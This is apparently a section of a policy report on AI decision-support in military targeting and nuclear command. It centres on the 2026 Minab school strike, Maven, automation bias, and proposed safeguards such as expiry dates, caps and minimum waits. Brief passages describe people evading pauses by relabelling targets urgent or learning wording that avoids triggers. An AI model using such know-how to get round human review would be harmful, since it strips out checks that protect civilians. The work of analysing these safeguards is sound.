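In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing a nuclear launch. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the agreement leaves out a less obvious problem, the information on which leaders base that judgment.

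Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear procedures, but considered its use in neighboring systems almost certain. For example, a language model might summarize reports about an enemy missile brigade for a conventional air campaign. An analyst might then copy a line from the summary into an intelligence estimate, and staff preparing options for the president might rely on the estimate without anyone knowing that a model wrote the line.

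The connections are hard to map. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. That is a sensible minimum, but someone paraphrasing the assessment could easily leave the disclosure out.

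Such indirect influence could matter even in the worst case, when a president has only minutes and looks mainly at satellite and radar data, because officers interpret a warning in light of what they already believe. In 1979, fairly calm relations with the Soviet Union helped some officers doubt the alarm. If a week of model-written summaries had persuaded them that an attack was coming, they might have been more likely to believe it.

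According to CBS News, an internal Pentagon memo implied that staff were using Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defense. "Nuclear weapons" could mean maintenance paperwork or warning systems, so the memo is weak evidence about the use of AI in launch decisions. It does suggest that the nuclear forces may not be isolated from language models.

### The case for connecting systems

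Separate systems also cause accidents, because they hide information and people have to copy it by hand. Stanley describes analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, estimated that staff once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

In Afghanistan, software that combined data from different sources revealed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Lawfare. The fighter pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994 had not received the helicopters' schedule. Disconnected databases were also part of the background to the strike on the school in Minab.

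Copying data by hand also introduces errors. If staff retype each target's coordinates into eight systems and make a mistake once in every 1,000 entries, about 0.8 percent of nominations will contain a wrong coordinate somewhere. In the illustrative chain, that is eight a day, or 40 percent of the 20 wrong nominations. A shared platform could remove nearly all of these copying errors.

These are strong reasons to connect systems, but weaker reasons to connect them through a language model. Palantir's data platform revealed the repeated raids, and American forces began using it in Afghanistan in 2011, long before today's language models. Coordinates and flight schedules fit into ordinary database fields. A language model adds most where the information exists only as prose, like the sergeant's rambling message about the convoy's new road, which might otherwise go unread.

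### What outsiders can't see

Most public information about Maven comes from the Pentagon and Palantir, both of which have reasons to praise it. Officials often cite a measure of output, the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran in 38 days. Stanley called the results "magic on the battlefield" at the conference that Harper covered. There seem to be no published figures on how many nominations were wrong, how many of them reviewers rejected, or how often a model's summary left out something important. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigor, but gives no error rate to support this.

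Maven's internal design is just as hard to judge, because public descriptions fit two possibilities. If its language models can read only a few kinds of document and can't write to other systems, most of the 90 paths in the ten-system example have no counterpart in Maven. If agents can query dozens of databases and pass results to one another, the example may understate Maven's complexity.

Outsiders may be learning less than before. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, experts urged it to share more with the public, as its predecessor had.

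In April 2025, Congress's auditors reviewed the Pentagon's wider effort to connect sensors and commanders, of which Maven is now a core part. According to CSIS, they found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort, wasn't tracking progress toward concrete goals, and had "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". A unit that discovers a dangerous path between two systems may therefore have no reliable way to warn other units.

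## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base, and an American target database still listed it as a military site.

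That entry was more than ten years old, so no language model wrote it. People dispute whether Maven, and the pace at which the military used it, helped the mistake get past everyone who could have caught it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. Most of the evidence about the American side therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

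### The morning and the death toll

February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., according to an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. When the news reached the school, staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children.

Accounts of the next two hours differ. The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45, according to Amnesty International (2026). Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, quotes an injured teacher who said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved children into a prayer room and phoned parents between the two explosions, which suggests a longer gap. If the teacher is right, nobody had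 time to learn anything from the first impact before the second.

Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used accurate guided weapons that had not gone astray, so the missiles probably hit what they were aimed at.

Iran's early casualty figures were higher than its later ones. Officials said in March that at least 175 people had died, and state media have reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. In April Minab's prosecutor lowered the total from 168 to 156, of whom 120 were students. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and treats 168 as the upper limit. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Because the figures are identical, the two counts may not be independent.

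### How a school stayed on a target list

The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Between 2013 and 2016 Iranians fenced it off from the base, and satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that they also removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still coded the building as a military target. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, used that data to create the strike coordinates. According to Newser's summary of a Washington Post report, the database listed the building as a factory.

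One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which recounts a Los Angeles Times report. An American official separately told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among military and intelligence staffs.

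The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was also not a high priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

A target list can become inaccurate as it ages. Suppose 0.2 percent of the buildings on a list change to civilian use each year. If nobody updates the list for ten years, about 2 percent of its entries will be wrong, which is the error rate in the illustrative chain. A list of 1,000 targets would then contain about 20 such errors, even though every entry was correct when it was added.

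The Decoder reports that staff used seven-year-old pictures, but the age of the pictures explains less of the error than it seems to. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that a satellite image from 2018 already showed bright walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. A seven-year-old picture was therefore recent enough to reveal the school, provided it was sharp and someone looked at it without assuming what the building was. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, so they may have trusted the label more than the picture.

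### Warnings, staff cuts and the first day

Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to Cohen's July article for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Analysts had not been able to update everything before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings seem to have concerned the target list in general, and nobody has reported that commanders were warned about the school in particular.

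Two safeguards that did not depend on the target database had also weakened. The first was the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, as Erfan recounts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut that staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike.

The second safeguard was the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating the list. People there already knew it was out of date.

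The missing staff could have made a difference. If checking one fixed target takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 takes about 333 hours. Working twelve-hour days, a team of ten could finish in three days, while one person would need four weeks. The 20-minute figure is a guess, and some buildings would take much longer. The school might not have, because it had an online presence and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

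On the first day, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Airwars found that the campaign hit more sites in its opening days than other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence on each target.

Planners can prepare fixed targets years ahead, so the strike rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Former officers told Semafor that the compound probably came from a list Central Command had built up over decades (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and they could also have asked intelligence agencies to vet it, an optional step. A former senior intelligence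 official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

The military had some reason to strike before it lost the advantage of surprise, since boats and officers can leave a naval base once a war starts. That reason is weaker for a single building at the edge of the base. By July, Central Command's chief was reportedly telling the White House that the list of targets had mostly run out, and the war was still going on in November. Waiting until the fourth day to strike any target with an old entry would probably have done very little harm to the military campaign.

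### Did AI contribute?

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. Analysts had missed the new walls and the separate entrance, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause.

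Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review had a different view. According to EconoTimes, they said Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also reduced the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but the article lists AI as one of three causes, along with outdated intelligence and the staff cuts.

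Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Semafor's sources mostly explained where the false information came from, while Bloomberg's mostly explained why nobody stopped it. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on the second point because they took part in the review, whereas several of Semafor's were describing what reviewers usually do. Albergotti may still be right that software that compared new photographs with old ones and searched the web would have found the school, but Maven was evidently not doing that for this site.

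Even if Palantir's defense is correct, staff were still relying on a check that the company says was never its responsibility, which is a serious problem. This was a form of automation bias. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) raises the related possibility that software "laundered" the old label by making it look like the result of fresh analysis.

Maven may also have contributed to the strike just by speeding up target preparation. Without it, staff probably could not have prepared so many targets for one day, and they might have left out the less important ones. This is speculation, because no public account gives the school's rank among the targets.

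Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and nobody has reported otherwise. That doesn't settle much, because the person probably saw the same label as everyone else.

The language model Claude was part of Maven in February, but there is no public account of it reading, summarizing or ranking anything about the school. Albergotti says it scans and summarizes documents. Officials told The New York Times that it does not directly create targets, although it works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with those descriptions.

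"Maven missed it" could refer to quite different software because, according to CSIS, one Pentagon office managed Maven's text functions before March 2026 and another produced its computer-vision models. Minab is therefore weak evidence about whether general-purpose models make accidents more likely than purpose-built software does. It is better evidence about what happens when a headquarters speeds up its decisions and removes the people who check them.

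### Was it a system accident?

Minab fits Perrow's theory well in one respect, because the wrong label was a common-mode failure. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have found the error. An estimate of civilian harm based on the same classification would probably have been too low, because it would have assumed no children were in the building.

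In other respects the case fits Perrow's theory badly. He worried about parts that affect one another in unexpected ways, but here the analyst's note had no effect on the target database because the databases were too loosely connected. The approvals did run on too tight a schedule, but one more connection between the databases might have saved the school. That is probably the best argument Maven's supporters could take from the case.

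Most of the weaknesses were also known in advance:

| Safeguard | What happened | Did anyone know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | It still listed the school as a military site | Yes, commanders had warnings that data on Iranian targets was badly out of date |
| The 2019 note | It stayed in a tool with no link to the database | Partly: auditors had criticized the database, but target staff apparently never saw the note |
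| No-strike list | Work on updating it stopped | Yes, according to a former official |
| Civilian-harm team | One person remained, and no specialist reviewed the site | Yes, the Pentagon had ordered the cuts |
| Maven | It did not flag the old data | Probably not, since some staff expected that it would |

By Perrow's standard, mistakes this large and avoidable rule out a system accident. The last row comes closest, because the staff cuts and the misplaced trust in Maven may have combined in a way nobody had noticed. But even this had a precedent in 1999, when the CIA supplied the wrong building for the strike that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and military planners assumed the agency had verified the site.

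Ding's theory about procurement explains more. The replacement for the old database was late, and the people using Maven expected a function that its developers had not built. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them. Palantir added such a feature within months of the strike, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

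Leveson's theory about control seems to fit best. Staff were already required to confirm what a building was used for, and the databases contained warnings that they had not done so, but nothing blocked commanders from approving the strike anyway. Better software might only have given them another warning to bypass. An interlock that held back any target with an old entry would have forced someone either to check the building or to take responsibility for striking it unchecked.

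### An investigation that few people can use

Within a week, the American military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that it was probably responsible for the strike, according to Cohen. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that third stage, which CNN's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. An American official responded that an independent investigation had replaced it.

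The officer who led that investigation submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it and let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved. Other commanders were still striking Iran and could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. The official explained that the failures went back years and needed further study. That may be true, but Central Command did not need the full history to tell other units to check how old their target data was.

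*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the pressure from Congress in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. More than three weeks after the elections, the findings were still secret. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operations in less than a month.

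The secrecy also leaves the legal questions open. Just Security argued in the spring that the strike broke the duty to verify targets but was probably not a war crime, which generally requires intent and knowledge. It said commanders were unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The warnings that CNN later reported seem to have been about the database as a whole. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Whether commanders knew this building was misclassified, or only that their list was unreliable, matters for both the law and the theories of accidents.

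### Do the reforms add slack or dependence?

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarizes another Bloomberg report. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more public information about civilian activity near targets, and the military has strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

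Public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it doesn't come from the DIA's label. A school's website or a map listing can reveal an error that reviewers wouldn't find by rereading the database. But a village clinic may have no website, and reviewers might take the lack of a listing as confirmation that the building is military.

The new procedures add slack only if strikes on unchecked targets have to wait. The published descriptions don't say whether they do, or whether commanders can still override a warning because they are in a hurry. They also mention no new civilian-harm staff. If Maven flags 5 percent of 1,000 targets and each flag takes 20 minutes to resolve, the flags create about 17 hours of work, too much for one specialist in a day.

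The Pentagon has replaced people with software more directly at its center for protecting civilians. The center cut most of its staff and scrapped a database of records while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

Some dependence on the new checks may be worth accepting. Suppose a target list contains 20 outdated labels and human reviewers alone find half, so 10 get through. If Maven now finds 80 percent, 4 remain, and reviewers who keep checking for themselves reduce that to 2. Even if they stop checking, only 4 get through. But if the headquarters also trusts the new check enough to approve three times as many targets, 12 get through, more than the original 10.

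Lewis advises militaries to look at what happens after a strike, because otherwise they can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse. The third stage of the damage assessment would have been one way to do that. Maven can't correct the official database by itself. If a reviewer rejects a target because Maven flagged it, but nobody updates the entry, the same building can appear on the next list.

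## Engineering evidence: designs that put slack between AI advice and military action

Maven's new warnings about old intelligence help only if the strike is delayed until someone has dealt with them. Many proposed safeguards for AI have the same limitation, because they add a message, a form or a second opinion without slowing the decision chain.

Most of these measures seem to have no published trials in a working targeting headquarters. The evidence for them comes from past accidents, laboratory tests, arithmetic and other fast automated systems, such as stock exchanges.

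### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) already requires some slack in weapons. If an autonomous weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its operator intended, it must stop or get the operator's input. After a software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work.

But the directive applies only to weapons, so it probably leaves out a language model that summarizes target folders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system, which could close this gap. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year, so the 2023 wording may have been replaced.

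A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text is looser, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defining an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve many such weapons, but the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

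A Senate committee's draft defense bill would require fail-safe manual control, records of how systems selected targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That collection could supply much of the data needed to test accident theories. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the systems, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The rules would also work only if people followed them, and Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

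### Advice with no route to a weapon

In an advice-only design, the model can put text on a screen but can't send commands to weapons or to the programs that issue orders. Engineers can enforce this with a data diode, a device that physically lets data through in only one direction. A false output then can't take effect until someone has read it.

Cutting the connection between a model and a weapon is a much stronger safeguard than telling the model to be careful, because a model with no route to a weapon can't fire it, whatever it writes. In Elbaum and Panter's crisis game, each simulated state took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game under the default settings, and there were none in ten games when the instructions asked for de-escalation strategies. But ten games are too few to show that such instructions are reliable. Even if one game in four included a nuclear action, ten games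 in a row without one would happen about 6 percent of the time.

The drawback is that someone has to transfer the advice to the next program by hand, which brings back copying errors. Ordinary software can avoid many of these errors by copying coordinates directly from the database.

People can still pass on an error. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that these tools structure a decision before any human is involved, and that people under time pressure struggle to verify the recommendations. The invented attack on the friendly convoy needed no link between the model and a weapon, because the analyst and the reviewer believed the same summary.

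### Narrow tasks and fixed forms

Probasco and colleagues want militaries to limit each language model to a defined set of tested tasks. They point out that a model may still not work when conditions change, as when one trained to find flooded buildings in Houston is used in Germany or Russia. They want commanders to treat permission to use a tool like permission to activate a weapon, and to tighten or withdraw it as the situation changes.

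Shanahan says that enforcing what an AI agent must not do is far harder than directing it toward specific tasks. An integrator should therefore list what each use may read and write, and block everything else. If a headquarters replaces a single model connected to ten systems with four separate uses, each of which reads three systems and writes to one other, the number of one-way paths between systems falls from 90 to 12. The four uses will still make the same misreadings if they run on the same model. An officer who finds the limits annoying may also paste text from one tool into another, restoring a path that doesn't appear on any diagram.

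The integrator can also have the model fill in a form instead of writing paragraphs. For a building, the form might have fields for its database number, how many people someone saw there and when, and the exact sentence in the original report that supports the entry. A short conventional program rejects the form if the number doesn't exist, the date is impossible or the sentence isn't in the report. With this form, the reviewer in the invented workshop case would have seen the caller's words, "cleared out", instead of the model's conclusion that no civilians were there.

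Such a check takes a fraction of a second, and testers can examine each rule separately. But a form can pass every rule and still be wrong. A compulsory yes-or-no question also forces the model to guess when it doesn't know, so the form needs an "unknown" option, and choosing it has to block approval until someone finds the answer. Without that block, the form makes the model's errors easier to spot but doesn't give anyone more time to look for them.

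### Expiry dates

Every fact in a target folder could carry the date and time it was last observed, and software could block approval when a decisive fact is too old. No such block was in place at Minab. The age limit might be six months for what a building is, a few hours for who is inside and a few minutes for where a truck is. Dating each fact separately would also address Assaad and Williams's worry that a recommendation may combine information from different moments.

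On the hypothetical ten-year-old list of 1,000 targets, a six-month limit would cut outdated entries from about 20 to one at most, provided the rechecks are accurate. Rechecking 1,000 buildings twice a year at 20 minutes each takes 667 hours, about four months of one analyst's time. Rechecking 13,000 targets, the number American forces struck in Iran, would take four or five full-time analysts. That is a small number for a large military, though some buildings would take much longer than 20 minutes.

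An automatic timer can hide information, as one did on the AWACS in 1994, so an expired fact should stay visible and block approval. The timer also has to run from the last observation, since an analyst who corrects a spelling mistake would otherwise make a ten-year-old label look new. Even a new observation may not help if the analyst trusts the label more than the picture, as staff at Minab may have done.

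### A source the model hasn't touched

A second source adds little if the same model summarized it. A reviewer could instead watch the original drone video, phone the unit responsible for the area or look at a public map. Satellites and radars provided this kind of independent check during the false alarm of June 1980.

Looking at such a source might add ten minutes to a 20-minute review. If the twenty reviewers in the illustrative chain did this for all 1,000 nominations, they would need 30,000 minutes a day and have only 28,800. If they did it only for the 200 nominations in or near civilian buildings, they would need 22,000 minutes, or 76 percent of their time. The model must not choose the 200, because a model that has misclassified a clinic as a headquarters will probably rate it as low risk. Choosing them by a fixed rule based on a map would be safer.

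As more staff use models to write their reports, sources produced without a model will become harder to find. Shanahan proposes that staff disclose their use of generative AI in assessments for nuclear planning. This would help in ordinary targeting too, particularly if software attached the disclosure to each document automatically.

### Minimum waits and the experience of stock markets

Financial exchanges provide unusually good records of what happens when a fast automated system is forced to pause. On May 6, 2010, heavy automated selling drove down American share prices within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Staff of the federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, later reported that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause. The contract's price steadied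 and soon began to recover. Many individual shares, which had no common halt, kept falling, and some traded for a cent.

The market might have turned at that moment anyway, but regulators found the case persuasive and introduced halts for individual shares that summer. On August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 halts stopped trading in 471 shares and funds. The funds' value depended on the shares they held, so dealers struggled to price a fund when trading in some of those shares had stopped or not yet begun, and the halts became another way for trouble to spread from one part of the market to another.

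China had a worse experience in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 percent. The market hit both limits on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators suspended the rule. One likely cause is what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt. In a mathematical model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, this kind of halt makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the limit.

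American trading halts worked better in March 2020, when they stopped the whole market for 15 minutes on each of four days. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, but its members had helped run the system, and nobody could observe the same four days without halts. Overall, the evidence favors pauses that give people time to bring in new information. It counts against limits that people can rush to act ahead of, and against stopping only one of several closely linked parts.

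A headquarters could impose a two-hour wait between approving a fixed target and ordering the strike. The wait would not depend on a threshold, but officers could avoid it by labeling a target urgent. If the share of targets labeled urgent rose from 5 to 30 percent after the rule began, the headquarters would know the rule was failing. Pauses that depend on a trigger may be easier to evade. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes automated warning systems that pause an engagement when they detect risk factors, and staff could learn which wording in a target folder avoids triggering a pause.

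The two-hour wait would not reduce the number of targets the headquarters handles. With 1,000 approvals a day, about 83 would be waiting at any moment, and the other steps would go on as before. But the wait would catch errors only if it were used to check for them. Software could search for reports that arrive during the two hours and return the folder to its reviewer if it finds any about the building.

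### A cap on nominations

Probasco and colleagues argue that the speed and number of decisions should match the quality of the process behind them. They cite reports that staff closely supervised Israel's Lavender system before October 2023. Afterwards, according to one account, staff "didn't go through" its outputs "one by one".

A daily cap on nominations would quantify this principle. If the headquarters plans to use 80 percent of its reviewers' 28,800 minutes a day, it has 23,040 minutes, enough for 1,152 nominations at 20 minutes each. That cap would allow the usual 1,000 nominations but not 1,500.

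The unused 20 percent is not waste. It covers breaks, and it also keeps the line short. Queueing formulas give the following average waits if nominations arrive at random and reviews vary in length around an average of 20 minutes:

| Share of reviewers' time in use | Nominations a day | Average wait for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,152 | About 1 minute |
| 95% | 1,368 | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 1,426 | About 95 minutes |

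Going from 95 to 99 percent adds only 58 nominations a day but lengthens the average wait by 80 minutes. Reviewers who see a queue that long will probably start to hurry.

A daily cap doesn't prevent a rush, so the headquarters would also need an hourly cap of 48. It would be best to leave excess nominations with the units that made them, where they put less pressure on reviewers.

The cap might restrict operations less than it seems. In the war on Iran, planners used AI to help prioritize targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), and American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day. Nominations outnumber strikes, but a cap of 1,152 would probably have mattered only in the first few days. Units might evade it by combining several buildings into one nomination, so the headquarters should count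 buildings. A reviewer who gets a whole naval base as one nomination could easily miss a school at its edge.

### Replacing a model, and working without one

A military that rents a model needs a contract that lets it freeze, or pin, the version it uses. The June memorandum covers actions that "materially modify" an AI system and requires tests of security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A headquarters would still have to decide whether a small update or a new hidden instruction counts as a material change.

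A new version could start with 50 nominations a day, much as a carrier's crew builds up slowly after a refit, and staff would check every nomination against the original reports. If the new version raised the share of wrong nominations from 2 to 4 percent, staff would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase after about 400 nominations, or eight days. Detecting a rise to 3 percent with the same probability would take four weeks. Military exercises offer an even safer first stage. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how allied forces tried decision-support tools during Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in 2025.

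Rollback, which means returning to the previous version when the new one causes trouble, also needs practice. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth began sending unwanted orders. Staff responded by removing the new software from the other seven, which activated the old code there too. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. A headquarters could reduce this risk by storing the model, its instructions, filters and database settings as one package and restoring them together.

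Pinning also delays improvements. Directive 3000.09 requires that engineers be able to reprogram autonomous weapons quickly to correct unintended behavior, and a headquarters using a pinned model would similarly need an exception for urgent repairs.

If neither version works, staff need a way to do the job by hand. Suppose a review takes an hour when reviewers have to read all the reports themselves. At 80 percent of capacity, the twenty reviewers could handle 384 nominations a day. Practicing manual review one day in fourteen would cut the headquarters' total output by about 4 percent. Probasco and colleagues would go further and make operators pass exams and units renew their certification frequently. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) adds another reason to practice, citing research suggesting that language-model tools can undermine human thought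 and communication.

A model from another supplier can take over if the first one fails or its supplier withdraws. A second model is less useful for checking the first one's answers, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Each model also needs its own tests, and reviewing their disagreements takes time. At ten minutes each, 100 disputed nominations a day would add 1,000 minutes of review.

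### Which measures loosen the coupling

Some of the measures create time or another way to do the job, while others mainly add something that can break. These ratings are judgments:

| Measure | Does it loosen coupling? | What it adds that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-only connection | Yes, if the hand-off was automatic before | Copying by hand |
| Fixed output format | No, though it makes errors easier to find | A checking program |
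| Narrow scope | No, though it removes connections | Permission settings |
| Expiry date | Yes, if it blocks approval | Date records and a clock |
| Untouched source | Yes, by offering another route to the facts | Labels showing which documents a model has changed |
| Minimum wait | Yes | A timer and an exception for urgent targets |
| Cap on nominations | Yes | A counter |
| Version pinning and rollback | Somewhat, by keeping a way back | Stored versions and the switch between them |
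| Manual fallback | Yes | Very little, but skills fade without practice |
| Varied models | As a spare, yes; as a checker, no | A whole second model |

The measures all draw on the same slack in reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers consult an untouched source in 200 cases a day and settle 100 disagreements between models. Together with the ordinary reviews, this takes 23,000 minutes for 1,000 nominations, or 23 minutes each, so the cap falls from 1,152 to about 1,000. Any further check would mean fewer nominations or more reviewers. If the headquarters adds a check to improve safety but keeps the old cap, it tightens the coupling by leaving reviewers less time for the rest of their work.

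### When waiting costs lives

A short-range ballistic missile can arrive within minutes, which leaves no time for long waits or phone calls. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting from senior review many supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is reasonable, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were providing this kind of defense.

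In missile defense, slack has to be built in before an attack. Crews can decide in advance what height, speed and direction make an object a threat, test the signals that identify friendly aircraft, and keep launchers on standby when nobody expects missiles. A language model could help plan safe air routes a day ahead, when people have time to check them. During an attack, a purpose-built tracker is a better choice than a language model because engineers can test it on the one task it performs.

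Some delays also lead to deaths in ordinary targeting. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts that autonomy is valuable for processing data, deciding quickly and operating where communications fail. Probasco and colleagues cite a rule associated with General Colin Powell that commanders need at least 40 percent of the relevant information but will often act too late if they wait for more than 70 percent.

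Whether a commander should wait for a check depends on the target. Suppose 2 percent of nominations are wrong, a ten-minute check catches 80 percent of those, and a wrong strike kills ten civilians on average (all figures here are invented). The check then saves an average of 0.16 lives per nomination. If the delay lets one missile launcher in five fire, and each one that fires kills two soldiers, waiting leads to an average of 0.4 deaths per launcher, so the commander should not wait. If delaying a warehouse strike leads to one death in 1,000 cases, waiting is better. Waiting is also better for launchers if 10 percent of those nominations are wrong, because the check then saves 0.8 lives. This comparison counts every life equally, a moral choice that some commanders would reject.

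The objection about delay is therefore strong for launchers, where they have a good record of being correctly identified, and weak for the fixed targets that make up most prepared lists. Directive 3000.09 similarly defines minimizing failures in weapons as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and says that this does not mean never attacking. Striking quickly also wastes weapons when the target is wrong. In the illustrative chain, reviewers who catch 16 of the day's 20 wrong nominations save at least 16 weapons for real targets.
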